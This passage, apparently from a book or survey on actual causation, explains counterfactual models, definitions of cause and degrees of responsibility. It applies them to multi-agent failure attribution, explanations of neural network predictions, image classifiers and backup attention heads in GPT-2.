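The patient gets treatment a and ends up in condition 2. We model chance as a random number U between 0 and 1, and divide that interval among the conditions in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Under treatment a, condition 2 covers 0.25 to 0.5, so U must be in that range. Under treatment b, condition 3 covers the same range, so the patient would certainly have ended up in condition 3. But if we order the conditions 1, 2, 4, 3, condition 4 covers that range under treatment b, and the patient would certainly have ended up there instead. Both models give exactly the probabilities in the table, so no experiment with the two treatments can distinguish them.

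Oberst and Sontag propose a different model of chance, called Gumbel-max. For each condition i, draw a separate noise value gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-shaped but lopsided distribution. The patient ends up in the condition with the largest value of

log pᵢ + gᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of condition i under the treatment given. This also reproduces the table. To answer the counterfactual question, sample noise values that would have led to condition 2 under treatment a, then keep them and switch to treatment b's probabilities. The patient would have stayed in condition 2 with probability 0.77 and ended up in condition 4 with probability 0.23.

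Condition 3 is now impossible, because Gumbel-max satisfies what Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. The outcome can switch from the observed one to another only if the new treatment multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the observed one's. Treatment b multiplies the probability of condition 2 by 1, of condition 3 by 0.83 and of condition 4 by 2.5, so the outcome can switch only to condition 4.

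Stability is a reasonable assumption, but it cannot be tested with data and does not always lead to sensible answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example in which a state normally has probability 0.6. Its counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1 depending on the causal model, and Gumbel-max makes it 0.65. Lally and colleagues find the increase hard to justify, because the process could have reached that state in the actual run and did not. They calculate the range of answers across all compatible models, then narrow it by requiring stability and ruling out such increases, which leaves exactly 0.6 in this example. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends such bounds to cases where the ordinary probabilities are also uncertain.

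Reporting a range is less convenient than reporting a single number, but it is more honest if someone's liability depends on the answer. Triantafyllou and colleagues use Gumbel-max in their experiments and assume that the noise values are fully known.

### Poisoned water and poisoned wine

Their examples need no noise. An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner, and his policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Let W₁ and W₂ be 1 if he poisons the water at the first and second chance respectively, and 0 otherwise. Then W₂ = 1 − W₁, and the victim dies if either is 1.

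| Variable | As it happened | W₁ set to 0 | W₁ set to 0, W₂ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁, poisons at first chance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W₂, poisons at second chance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D, victim dies | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing W₁ alone does not save the victim, because the assassin then uses his second chance. Triantafyllou and colleagues let a but-for cause consist of several actions, as long as no smaller set would do. Here both actions are needed, so the cause of death is that the assassin poisoned the water and later left it alone. It is absurd to count leaving the water alone as part of the cause of a poisoning. The HP definition avoids this by freezing W₂ at its actual value of 0, just as it froze Billy's miss, so the first poisoning is a cause by itself.

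In the other example, the HP definition gives the strange answer. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or in his wine, and it works only if that drink is the one poisoned. The assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies.

The assassin's choice is a but-for cause, because the victim would have lived if the poison had gone into the water. The bodyguard's choice is not, because if he had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. But under the HP definition, we can hold the poison fixed in the wine and move the antidote there too. The victim then lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of a death he could not have prevented. The antidote was in the wrong drink, as a defender of this verdict could point out, but only because the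 assassin saw where it went and poisoned the other one.

Appealing to normality helps with simpler antidote stories but not with this one. Given what the assassin wants, it would be abnormal for the poison and the antidote to end up in the same drink. But the assassin's choice counts as a cause only because of what would happen in that case. If the test excludes the case as abnormal, nothing counts as a cause of the death.

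### Two requirements and a revised definition

Triantafyllou and colleagues draw a requirement from each story. Both concern the witness, meaning the changed scenario that shows something to be a cause.

- **Counterfactual eligibility.** An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the witness scenario as when it actually acted. The assassin's second decision fails this requirement, because he actually found the water poisoned and would have found it clean.
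- **Actual cause-witness minimality.** The cause and its contingency must be minimal when taken together. The HP definition requires only the cause to be minimal. In the wine story, it needs two actions to make the bodyguard a cause (his own and the frozen poisoning), although changing the poisoning alone would have saved the victim.

The revised definition starts with a but-for cause, a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. It then splits this set into the cause, which contains the actions that agents would have taken in the same information state, and the contingency, which contains the rest. Unlike in the 2015 HP definition, the contingency may include actions at values they did not actually have.

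| Story | But-for | HP | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chances to poison | poisoning, then leaving the water alone | poisoning | poisoning |
| Antidote in the other drink | assassin's choice | assassin's choice; bodyguard's choice | assassin's choice |

The revised definition gives the better answer in both stories, but it allows only actions in the cause or the contingency, so it cannot hold fixed an event such as Billy's rock missing the bottle. If Suzy and Billy throw without reacting to each other, the smallest set of actions whose change would have saved the bottle contains both throws, and changing them leaves both children's information states the same. The cause is therefore both throws together, so the revised definition does not capture the distinction between Suzy and Billy that the HP definition was built to capture.

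### Less responsibility for planning a second attempt

Triantafyllou and colleagues first adapt Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility to agents who act more than once. For each cause, let k be the number of actions in the cause and its contingency, and m the number of the agent's actions in the cause. The agent's degree of responsibility is the largest value of m/k.

This gives the assassin with two chances a degree of 1/2, because his second action is in the contingency. If he had planned to poison the water only at the first chance, his degree would have been 1. A killer could therefore halve his responsibility by planning to try again if the first attempt failed.

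To prevent this, Triantafyllou and colleagues don't count an agent's own contingency actions in k, which brings the assassin's degree back to 1. They also replace the largest value with a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, so an agent who could have changed the result in more ways can receive a higher degree. Consider the four-player team that needed C, D and either A or B to succeed. When everyone fails, equal weights leave C and D at 1/3 but lower A and B to 1/6, in line with how people judged them.

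### Six rounds of Goofspiel

Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated the card game Goofspiel to see how often the definitions disagree. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N, and the prizes are a shuffled deck of the same numbers. In each round, the players see the next prize card and bid one card each, and the highest bidder scores the number on the prize card. In their version, two teams of two add up their bids, and nobody scores on a tie.

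The analysis covers one team, Agent 0 and Agent 1, and treats their opponents as part of the environment. Agent 0 tries to bid a card equal to the prize. Agent 1 bids its highest card for large prizes and its lowest for small ones. The opponents choose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents lost or drew and searched them for every cause involving at most four actions, counting those in the contingency.

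Even in a very simple game, the outcome can have many causes. In one five-round game, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, every player bid the card that matched each prize, and the result was 0-0. Under the revised definition, the agents' failure to win had nine causes. Counting the alternative bids and contingencies for each cause separately gives 19 combinations. For instance, the agents would have won by a point if Agent 0 had opened with its 1 instead of its 5.

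These degrees of responsibility follow from the published list of 19:

| What counts | Agent 0 | Agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's best single cause (original measure) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Each cause once | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Each cause once per set of alternative bids | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| All 19 combinations | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Agent 0 is twice as responsible as Agent 1 on the original measure and about half as responsible on the last one. Agent 0 could have changed the result with no contingency, while Agent 1 had more ways to change it. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave the choice of weights open, so anyone using the measure has to decide which of these two facts matters more.

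In six rounds, the agents take 12 actions in total, and most games had at least 13 causes. In most games, the HP definition counted at least two actions as parts of causes, and the but-for test counted at least three, although the eligibility requirement would put those actions in the contingency instead. Most games also had at least four HP causes that violated the minimality requirement, which but-for causes always satisfy.

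Correcting these violations changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50% to 112% in a single game, depending on the measure. The original measure was the most sensitive to eligibility violations, but correcting minimality violations changed it in only one of the 250 games. The experiment shows that the disagreements are common in an ordinary game, not only in contrived stories about assassins. It cannot show which definition is right, because it counts violations of requirements that the experimenters themselves proposed.

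### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can look important only because of how someone else would have responded to a different one. Suppose an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override its recommendations. The AI recommends treatment C, and the patient dies. If it had recommended E, the patient would have lived, but perhaps only because the clinician would have rejected E and chosen something better.

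Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate these possibilities by comparing three scenarios:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. The AI recommends C, as it actually did.
3. The AI recommends C and repeats its actual later recommendations, but the clinician acts as in scenario 1.

The difference in the patient's chances between scenarios 3 and 2 is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. In a simulation, the researchers looked at failed treatments and selected alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even with a clinician who trusted the AI fairly often, close to 40% of the AI's selected actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. Someone who looked only at the total effect would often blame the AI for a result that depended on the clinician's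 response.

The calculation again needs an assumption about chance. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the noise works like the number line in the treatment example, with the outcomes in a known order. In another simulation they deliberately used a wrong order, and the errors could be large.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides up the whole effect of an action. In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this effect, 54.4% comes from changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards. The method uses Shapley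 values to split the second part between the clinician and the AI.

A clinician who has never worked with this AI may be expected to foresee how a drug affects a patient, but not how the AI will respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that such a clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame, excluding the 26.5% that comes from the AI's responses. This is a good way to include foreseeability in the calculation, but someone still has to decide what the clinician should have foreseen.

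The method gives a less convincing result when one agent directs others. In a second simulation, a language model told two robots which objects to collect and where to take them. When the researchers forced one robot to pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but the method gave it no share of the effect because it could not move anything itself. By the same reasoning, a manager who only gives orders would never get a share.

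### When the AI decides whether to ask

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider systems in which an AI makes a decision itself if it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a person. They sort errors by asking whether the person would have made the same mistake working alone:

| Type of error | Who is responsible | Errors in the X-ray test |
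|---|---|---|
| Avoidable: the person would have been right | the AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |
| Inevitable, not flagged | the AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
| Inevitable, flagged | the person | 2 |

The test used chest X-rays that might show pneumonia. A small neural network acted as the AI and a stronger one as the doctor, so the figures don't measure how real doctors perform. Sharing the work lowered the F1 score, a measure of diagnostic accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.896 to 0.831. Qi and colleagues treat the drop of 0.065 as the blameworthiness of deploying the shared system.

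The middle row departs from every causal definition discussed here. Flagging those 83 cases would have changed nothing, because the stand-in doctor would have made the same mistakes. Qi and colleagues defend the rule by saying that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking for help might prevent a bad outcome. That is a reasonable duty to impose on a designer, but the rule then assigns responsibility for more than half of the errors in the test for breaking a duty, not for causing harm.

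In Qi and colleagues' other case study, GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading school essays. The resulting grades had an agreement score of 0.478 with the original ones, where 1 is perfect agreement, so Qi and colleagues put the blameworthiness at 0.522. This treats the human grades as correct by definition, so any improvement on them would count as an error.

### Which agent, and at which step?

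Developers now build teams of language-model agents that search the web, write code and check each other's work. When a team fails, someone has to read a long log to find out why. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this instead. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, identifying for each one the agent responsible and the step where it made its decisive error.

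Zhang and colleagues use a counterfactual definition, in which a mistaken action qualifies as a decisive error if the team would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, the earlier steps unchanged, and the later ones adjusted "to ensure correctness". If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

If later steps are adjusted so that everything after a correction goes right, correcting the first mistake will nearly always lead to success, even if the team would in fact have made another fatal error later. Letting the other agents follow their actual policies would avoid this, but then a failure with two separate fatal mistakes would have no decisive error, since correcting either one alone would not prevent it. In practice, the experts read the logs and chose the mistakes they considered most serious. Before discussing their labels, they were unsure about 15 to 30% of them.

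Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find the errors. The table averages their results for automatically generated and hand-built teams, with and without access to the right answer to the task:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
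| Read one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No method was best at both tasks, and reading the whole log found the step less often than guessing did. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to almost zero. The methods were more useful in aggregate, since all three correctly identified which agent in the hand-built team made decisive errors most often.

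Later models do better on the same 184 failures but are still not accurate enough to rely on. *DeFA* (2026) uses the step-by-step method as a baseline with three models. The models identified the correct agent in 41 to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22 to 27%. About 60% of their answers were within three steps of the labeled step.

The labels may be part of the problem. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that low scores are largely due to benchmarks that allow only one culprit, and finds that models' answers match people's better when several are allowed. This fits the Goofspiel results, since if most six-round games have at least 13 causes, a failure in a 100-step log is unlikely to have just one.

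A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, gets its labels by experiment. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. Each inserted error is therefore a but-for cause of the failure. But the method leaves out failures in which either of two independent mistakes would have been enough, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) finds that in three benchmarks, including this one, simple predictors that never compare steps can match or beat GPT-4.1. On a benchmark with both inserted and natural errors, a classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones.

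Triantafyllou and colleagues' revised definition would be hard to apply to these teams. A language-model agent's information state is roughly all the text it has received. Changing an early message changes that text, even if only by a word, for every agent that later reads the message, so their actions would all move from the cause to the contingency. To avoid this, someone would have to decide which differences in wording matter.

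Researchers also disagree about how to treat chance when a language model is one of the agents. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses Gumbel-max for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model generates, and keeps the same noise when the user's request changes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) objects that noise tied to individual tokens does not reliably preserve meaning. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, thinks the noise is unnecessary. He says one can find out what a model might have answered to a different prompt by running it on that prompt, several times if necessary. In his view, stability is an optional preference for answers close to the original one, and it hinders the search for a small change to the prompt that would have made a big difference.

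Beckers's approach is simpler and works with any model, but a team's failure can also depend on chance events outside the model. If a website happened to be down, a fair test of an agent's decision should keep the website down. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that such a test can easily go wrong. They argue that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event should restore the system to a saved point, change only what the agent sees of its history, and let it continue. Many existing methods only ask a language model to read the log and judge what would have happened.

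Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The saved copies were identical, but the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the position of the random number generator, which in a causal model is part of the exogenous noise. Once they saved and restored that position too, all 24 runs matched. The final result was the same in every run even without this correction, and no language model took part, so they could not measure how often the omission would lead someone to blame the wrong step.

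## A network rates a loan applicant: computing the causes of one prediction

A single prediction by one network is simpler to analyze than a team's failure, because a trained network of the kind discussed here is a fixed calculation with no randomness. Anyone can change the input and see exactly how the output changes, but there may be far too many possible changes to try them all.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) works through a small loan example. A bank's network turns five yes-or-no features of an applicant into a risk score between 0 and 1, and the bank treats a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. The features affect one another. For example, high expenses without a high income can cause negative cashflow. In the equations below, ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so when an unobserved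 factor U is 1, it reverses the result of the rule beside it. For this applicant, U₂ and U₄ are 1 and U₃ is 0.

| Feature | Equation | As it happened | E set to 0 | C set to 0 | C set to 0, S held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, high income | U₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G, guarantor | U₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E, high expenses | I ⊕ U₃ | 1 | 0 (set) | 1 | 1 |
| C, negative cashflow | (E and not I) ⊕ U₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 (set) | 0 (set) |
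| S, unsecured exposure | (C and not G) ⊕ U₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (held) |
| Network's rating | | high (0.66) | low (0.41) | high | low |

High expenses are a but-for cause of the rating, since the score falls to 0.41 without them. Negative cashflow is not a but-for cause, because removing it gives the applicant unsecured exposure (S), and the rating stays high. But if we remove negative cashflow while holding S at its actual value of 0, as AC2 allows, the rating falls to low. Negative cashflow is therefore also a cause, with S as the contingency. No other set of features is a minimal cause. If we count the held variable, as Alechina and colleagues do, high expenses have a degree of responsibility of 1 and negative cashflow has 1/2.

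Strangely, a borrower whose cashflow improves ends up with unsecured exposure, because U₄ reverses the rule for S in every situation, including ones that did not occur. If U₄ instead stood for something that simply protects this applicant from exposure, S would stay at 0, and negative cashflow would be a but-for cause with responsibility 1. The answer depends on an assumption about unobserved factors, as it does with Oberst and Sontag's two treatments.

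### Treating the features as independent

Many tools for explaining predictions ignore the equations and change each feature as if it affected no other feature. Strobel and colleagues use a second applicant to show why this is a problem. This applicant has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but neither high income nor negative cashflow. The network also rates this applicant high risk.

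| Features linked by the equations | Features treated as independent |
|---|---|
| lack of a high income | lack of a high income, high expenses |
| high expenses, unsecured exposure (C held) | lack of a high income, unsecured exposure |
| | high expenses, unsecured exposure |

With the equations in place, a high income would also have removed the high expenses, and the rating would have dropped, so income is a cause by itself. The independent analysis instead yields two larger sets that contain income, both of which fail AC3. A bank using that analysis would tell the applicant to change two things when changing income alone would be enough.

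This result also depends on ⊕. U₃ is 1 for the second applicant, so a higher income leads to lower expenses. If the applicant instead had medical bills that kept expenses high at any income, income would no longer be a cause by itself, and the three pairs in the right-hand column would be the correct answer. Adding links between features improves an explanation only if the links are right, including for people who don't fit the usual pattern.

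### How many combinations there are

When we test a candidate cause, each feature is either part of the candidate, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation. There are 3ⁿ ways to assign these roles to n features. In 2ⁿ of these, no feature is part of the candidate, which leaves 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs of a candidate and a contingency.

| Features | Candidate sets | Pairs of candidate and contingency |
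|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 211 |
| 28 | 268 million | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10⁴⁷⁷ |

A computer that checked a billion pairs per second would take more than six hours to check every pair for 28 features. It would not finish in any practical amount of time for 1,000 features, let alone for a language model's billions of parameters.

Cleverer programming can help in many cases but probably not in all of them. Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows in the worst case, and the result here depends on the version of the HP definition:

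| Version | Is this one variable a cause? | Is this set of variables a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete if every variable has two values, otherwise Σ₂ᵖ-complete | the same, because causes are always single variables |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᵖ-complete |

Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved the results for the 2001 version. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, proved those for the 2005 version, and Halpern proved those for the 2015 version. (An appendix by Strobel and colleagues gives D₂ᵖ for the 2015 version, but that is the 2005 result.) "Complete" means that a problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. The classes are:

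- **NP.** Whenever the answer is yes, some piece of evidence makes it quick to confirm. For AC2 in the 2015 version, the evidence is a contingency and a new value for the candidate, because solving the model once shows whether they work.
- **co-NP.** Whenever the answer is no, some piece of evidence makes that quick to confirm. AC3 is of this kind, because a smaller set that passes the test proves that the candidate is not minimal.
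- **D₁ᵖ.** The answer is yes only if an NP question and a co-NP question both have the answer yes. Here these are AC2 and AC3.
- **Σ₂ᵖ.** Even with the evidence in hand, confirming a yes is itself a co-NP problem. In the 2005 version, someone who proposes a contingency must still show that the outcome survives when only some of the changes are made, and the number of such combinations grows exponentially.
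- **D₂ᵖ.** This combines a Σ₂ᵖ question with one of the opposite kind, just as D₁ᵖ combines NP with co-NP.

Halpern's 2015 revision therefore made the problem easier. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve it quickly on every model under any of the three versions.

### Ruling out many contingencies at once

These results concern the worst case, and an algorithm may do much better on typical ones. Strobel and colleagues test whole groups of contingencies together:

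1. Choose a candidate cause, starting with single features, and reverse its value. For every other feature, leave open whether the test holds it or lets it follow its equation.
2. Work out what values each feature could take. A feature that comes out the same either way keeps that value, and one that could differ gets the range from 0 to 1. To pass ranges through the equations, the algorithm replaces logic with arithmetic: "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and a ⊕ b becomes a + b − 2ab.
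3. Pass the ranges through the network layer by layer, keeping the lowest and highest value that each unit could have. This gives a lowest and a highest score, and every score the group can produce lies between them.
4. If the whole range is at or above 0.5, discard the group. If the whole range is below 0.5, the candidate is a cause. If the range crosses 0.5, choose one open feature and split the group in two, with the feature held in one half and following its equation in the other. Then repeat from step 2 for each half.
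5. Skip any larger set that contains a cause already found, because it would fail AC3.

For the first applicant, each single feature has 16 possible contingencies. Changing E affects no other feature, so one calculation gives a score of 0.41 for all 16. Changing G gives a range from 0.35 to 0.83, which spans 0.5 and so doesn't show whether G is a cause. The algorithm then splits on S, and the ranges for both halves are at or above 0.5, so G is not a cause. The 0.35 was a cautious lower bound, and no real combination in the group scores that low. Income starts with a range from 0.08 to 1.00, and the algorithm needs two rounds of splitting to rule it out.

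The algorithm uses 15 range calculations in total to check the 80 pairs for single features. Of the 26 larger sets, 22 contain at least one of the two causes and need no test. The algorithm tests the other four and rejects them.

This method is guaranteed to find every minimal cause and a smallest contingency for each, unlike a method that samples combinations. It saves time only when it can discard groups early. In the worst case, it examines about twice as many groups as there are pairs, and each range calculation takes longer than running the network.

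### Where exact search stops

Strobel and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated causal models, each with a network trained on its variables. They ran it nine times at each size, with a limit of 180 seconds per run. An event counted as a cause if changing it could move the network's output by more than 0.3.

With 20 variables, the new algorithm took a median of 5.8 seconds, compared with 92.0 seconds for exhaustive search, which never finished within the time limit on anything larger. The new algorithm solved every case with up to 28 variables, and at 28 there are 2.3 × 10¹³ pairs. It solved two thirds of the cases with 30 variables, one in nine with 32, and none with 34. The number of input variables limited the method in these tests, rather than the size of the network. At 10 variables, raising the number of hidden units from 96 to 8,160 hardly changed the running time.

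Of the 115 cases it solved, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one, and 18.3% had none because no permitted change moved the output far enough. An explanation that gives a single cause will therefore often leave others out. A full list may also be of little use, because the solved cases had 10,885 minimal causes in total, an average of about 95 each, and only 1.7% of them involved one or two variables. A lender could not put such a list in a refusal letter, and the definition gives no rule for choosing among the entries.

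Strobel and colleagues also applied the algorithm to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance program in the United States. They trained a network to predict which households' benefit decisions a reviewer would find wrong. Its inputs were 20 yes-or-no features, 10 of which follow from the other 10 under the program's rules. The households it flagged had 11 distinct profiles among them, and the algorithm took a median of 4.6 seconds per profile to find every minimal cause.

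Treating the 20 features as independent raised the median number of causes per profile from 23 to 50. Strobel and colleagues then repeated the change for each of the 1,118 causes from the independent analysis, this time letting the rules update the other features. The household stayed flagged in 14.9% of cases, so they call those causes spurious.

"Spurious" here reflects a stricter standard than the HP definition. AC2 allows the test to hold every other feature at its actual value, as the independent analysis does, so all 1,118 sets satisfy AC2. Any that are not causes must fail AC3. In the loan example, the stricter standard would also make negative cashflow spurious, even though the algorithm reports it as a cause, because the first applicant stays high risk once S follows its equation.

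The stricter standard seems better for someone who wants to know what to change. The food-assistance model has one feature for "has an elderly or disabled member" and another for its opposite. A contingency can hold one fixed while changing the other, which tests the network on a household that could not exist. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against variables for logically related events would exclude such a pair. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a reported cause may be a derived feature, such as eligibility, that no caseworker could change directly.

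### Tens of thousands of pixels

A photograph has far more than 28 inputs, so a method for images has to approximate. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, a tool that looks for a small set of pixels sufficient for the network to give the same label when all the other pixels are replaced with a plain value.

ReX divides the image at random into four rectangles and tries covering every combination of them. It gives each rectangle a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles it must cover before covering this one changes the label. It then divides each rectangle with high responsibility into four, and continues until the rectangles contain fewer than ten pixels. After 20 random starts, ReX averages each pixel's responsibility and uncovers pixels from the highest average down until the label returns.

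This takes about six seconds per image, and the number of times ReX runs the network grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. The version published in June 2026 reports these average sizes for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, alongside those for LIME, a popular tool that fits a simple model around one input:

| Network | ReX, share of image | LIME, share of image |
|---|---|---|
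| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| ViT | 16.9% | 22.5% |

The paper's overall figure of 3 to 5% of the image fits the first two networks but not the third. The sets are not guaranteed to be minimal, although a smaller set contains fewer irrelevant pixels.

Treating pixels as independent, as ReX does, is much more justified than treating a loan applicant's income and expenses that way. Covering a cat's ear in a photograph does not change the pixels that show its eye. Holding other pixels fixed therefore makes no difference, so the contingencies can be omitted. Chockler and colleagues prove that the exact problem is then co-NP-complete, and that checking a single pixel is quick. The drawback is that the covered images look unlike anything in the training data. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which also uses ReX, acknowledges that this is true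 of virtually every image the tool creates. A pixel's score may partly reflect how the network reacts to large blank areas.

The two methods also differ in what they compute. Strobel and colleagues look for changes that would have altered the prediction, while ReX looks for parts of the input that are enough to produce it. For the first loan applicant, the smallest set of features that guarantees a high-risk rating is negative cashflow and high expenses together, although changing either could have lowered the rating. Someone deciding what to fix needs the causes, but a sufficient set may be more useful for checking whether the network used the right part of a picture.

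Images can also have several sufficient sets. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) describe a tennis photograph that ResNet50 labels "racket". Two of the sets they found include part of the racket. A third shows only part of the player's shorts, yet the network's confidence is slightly higher for it (0.25) than for the other two (about 0.23). A tool that stopped at the first set could have missed that the network labels the shorts "racket".

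Covering pixels is less informative when the network detects no abnormality, for example when it labels a brain scan "no tumor". In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a small change that would make the network report a tumor. They find a similar scan that the network labels as showing a tumor and use ReX to identify the pixels responsible for that label. They then move values in a small patch of the first scan toward the values of those pixels until its label changes. The edited scan need not show a realistic tumor, because the aim is to find out what the network would label as one.

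### Why the network learned the rule

These methods all treat the trained network as one fixed equation. They can show that high expenses raised the first applicant's score from 0.41 to 0.66, but not why the network penalizes high expenses. Borrowers with high expenses may have defaulted more often in the training data, or the bank may have recorded expenses carefully only for borrowers it already distrusted. Either history could have produced the same network, and the methods would then find the same causes among the inputs. Likewise, the network may classify the shorts as a racket because the two often appear together in training photographs, but covering pixels cannot confirm that.

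Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, points out that responsibility scores of this kind are local, meaning that they apply to one input and do not explain the classifier's general behavior. They also do not show whether the classifier is accurate. The food-assistance network was right about 62.8% of test households, barely better than the 60.3% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. The algorithm can list every cause of the network's decision to flag a household, but those causes are weak evidence about what leads caseworkers to make errors. Explaining why the network learned its rule would require a model that also treats the network's parameters as variables and includes equations for the training that set them.

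## A language model with backup components: preemption inside a network

Researchers can also intervene on the parts inside a trained network instead of changing its input. They sometimes find a version of the Suzy and Billy case, in which one component produces the output and others take over if it is switched off. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the best-known example in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They studied how the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, "Mary".

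GPT-2 keeps a list of numbers for each word of the text, and its layers add to these lists in turn. An attention head is a component that moves information between words. At each word, it gives a weight to every earlier word and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. After the last layer, the network turns the last word's list into a score for every possible next word. Wang and colleagues measured the margin, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind, and GPT-2 gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of them.

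They traced most of the computation for this task to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to make later heads attend less to "John". Three heads, the name movers, then copy the remaining name to the output. Two more heads counteract the name movers and lower the margin.

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about who is who. In a causal model of the network, the text is the context, the heads' outputs are endogenous variables, and an ablation is an intervention. Ablating a head and letting the rest of the network respond is therefore a but-for test.

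When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name to the output. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers", although only four closely resemble the originals.

### Holding the backups at their actual values

If the backups compensated perfectly for the loss of the name movers, the but-for test would miss the name movers, just as it misses Suzy's throw because of Billy's. GPT-2's backups compensate only partly, so the test finds the name movers but understates their role. One possible remedy, based on the HP definition, is to ablate the name movers while holding the backups at the outputs they had before the ablation.

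Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran this experiment on their own set of sentences:

| | Intact network | Name movers ablated | Name movers ablated, backups held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups' direct contribution | 0.57 | 1.68 | 0.57 (held) |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | 1.72 |

Under the but-for test, the name movers' effect is 0.28. With the backups held fixed, it is 0.85, about three times as large. Even 0.85 may be too low, because holding the backups fixed removes the 1.11 they had added, yet the margin falls by only another 0.57. Other parts of the network are presumably compensating too.

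The HP definition needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as "the margin is at least 2". If we treat these averages as a single case, ablating the name movers alone leaves the margin above 2 (2.29), but ablating them while holding the backups fixed brings it below 2 (1.72). The name movers therefore satisfy AC2, with the backups as the contingency. For AC3, we would also have to check that no smaller group of name movers passes the test.

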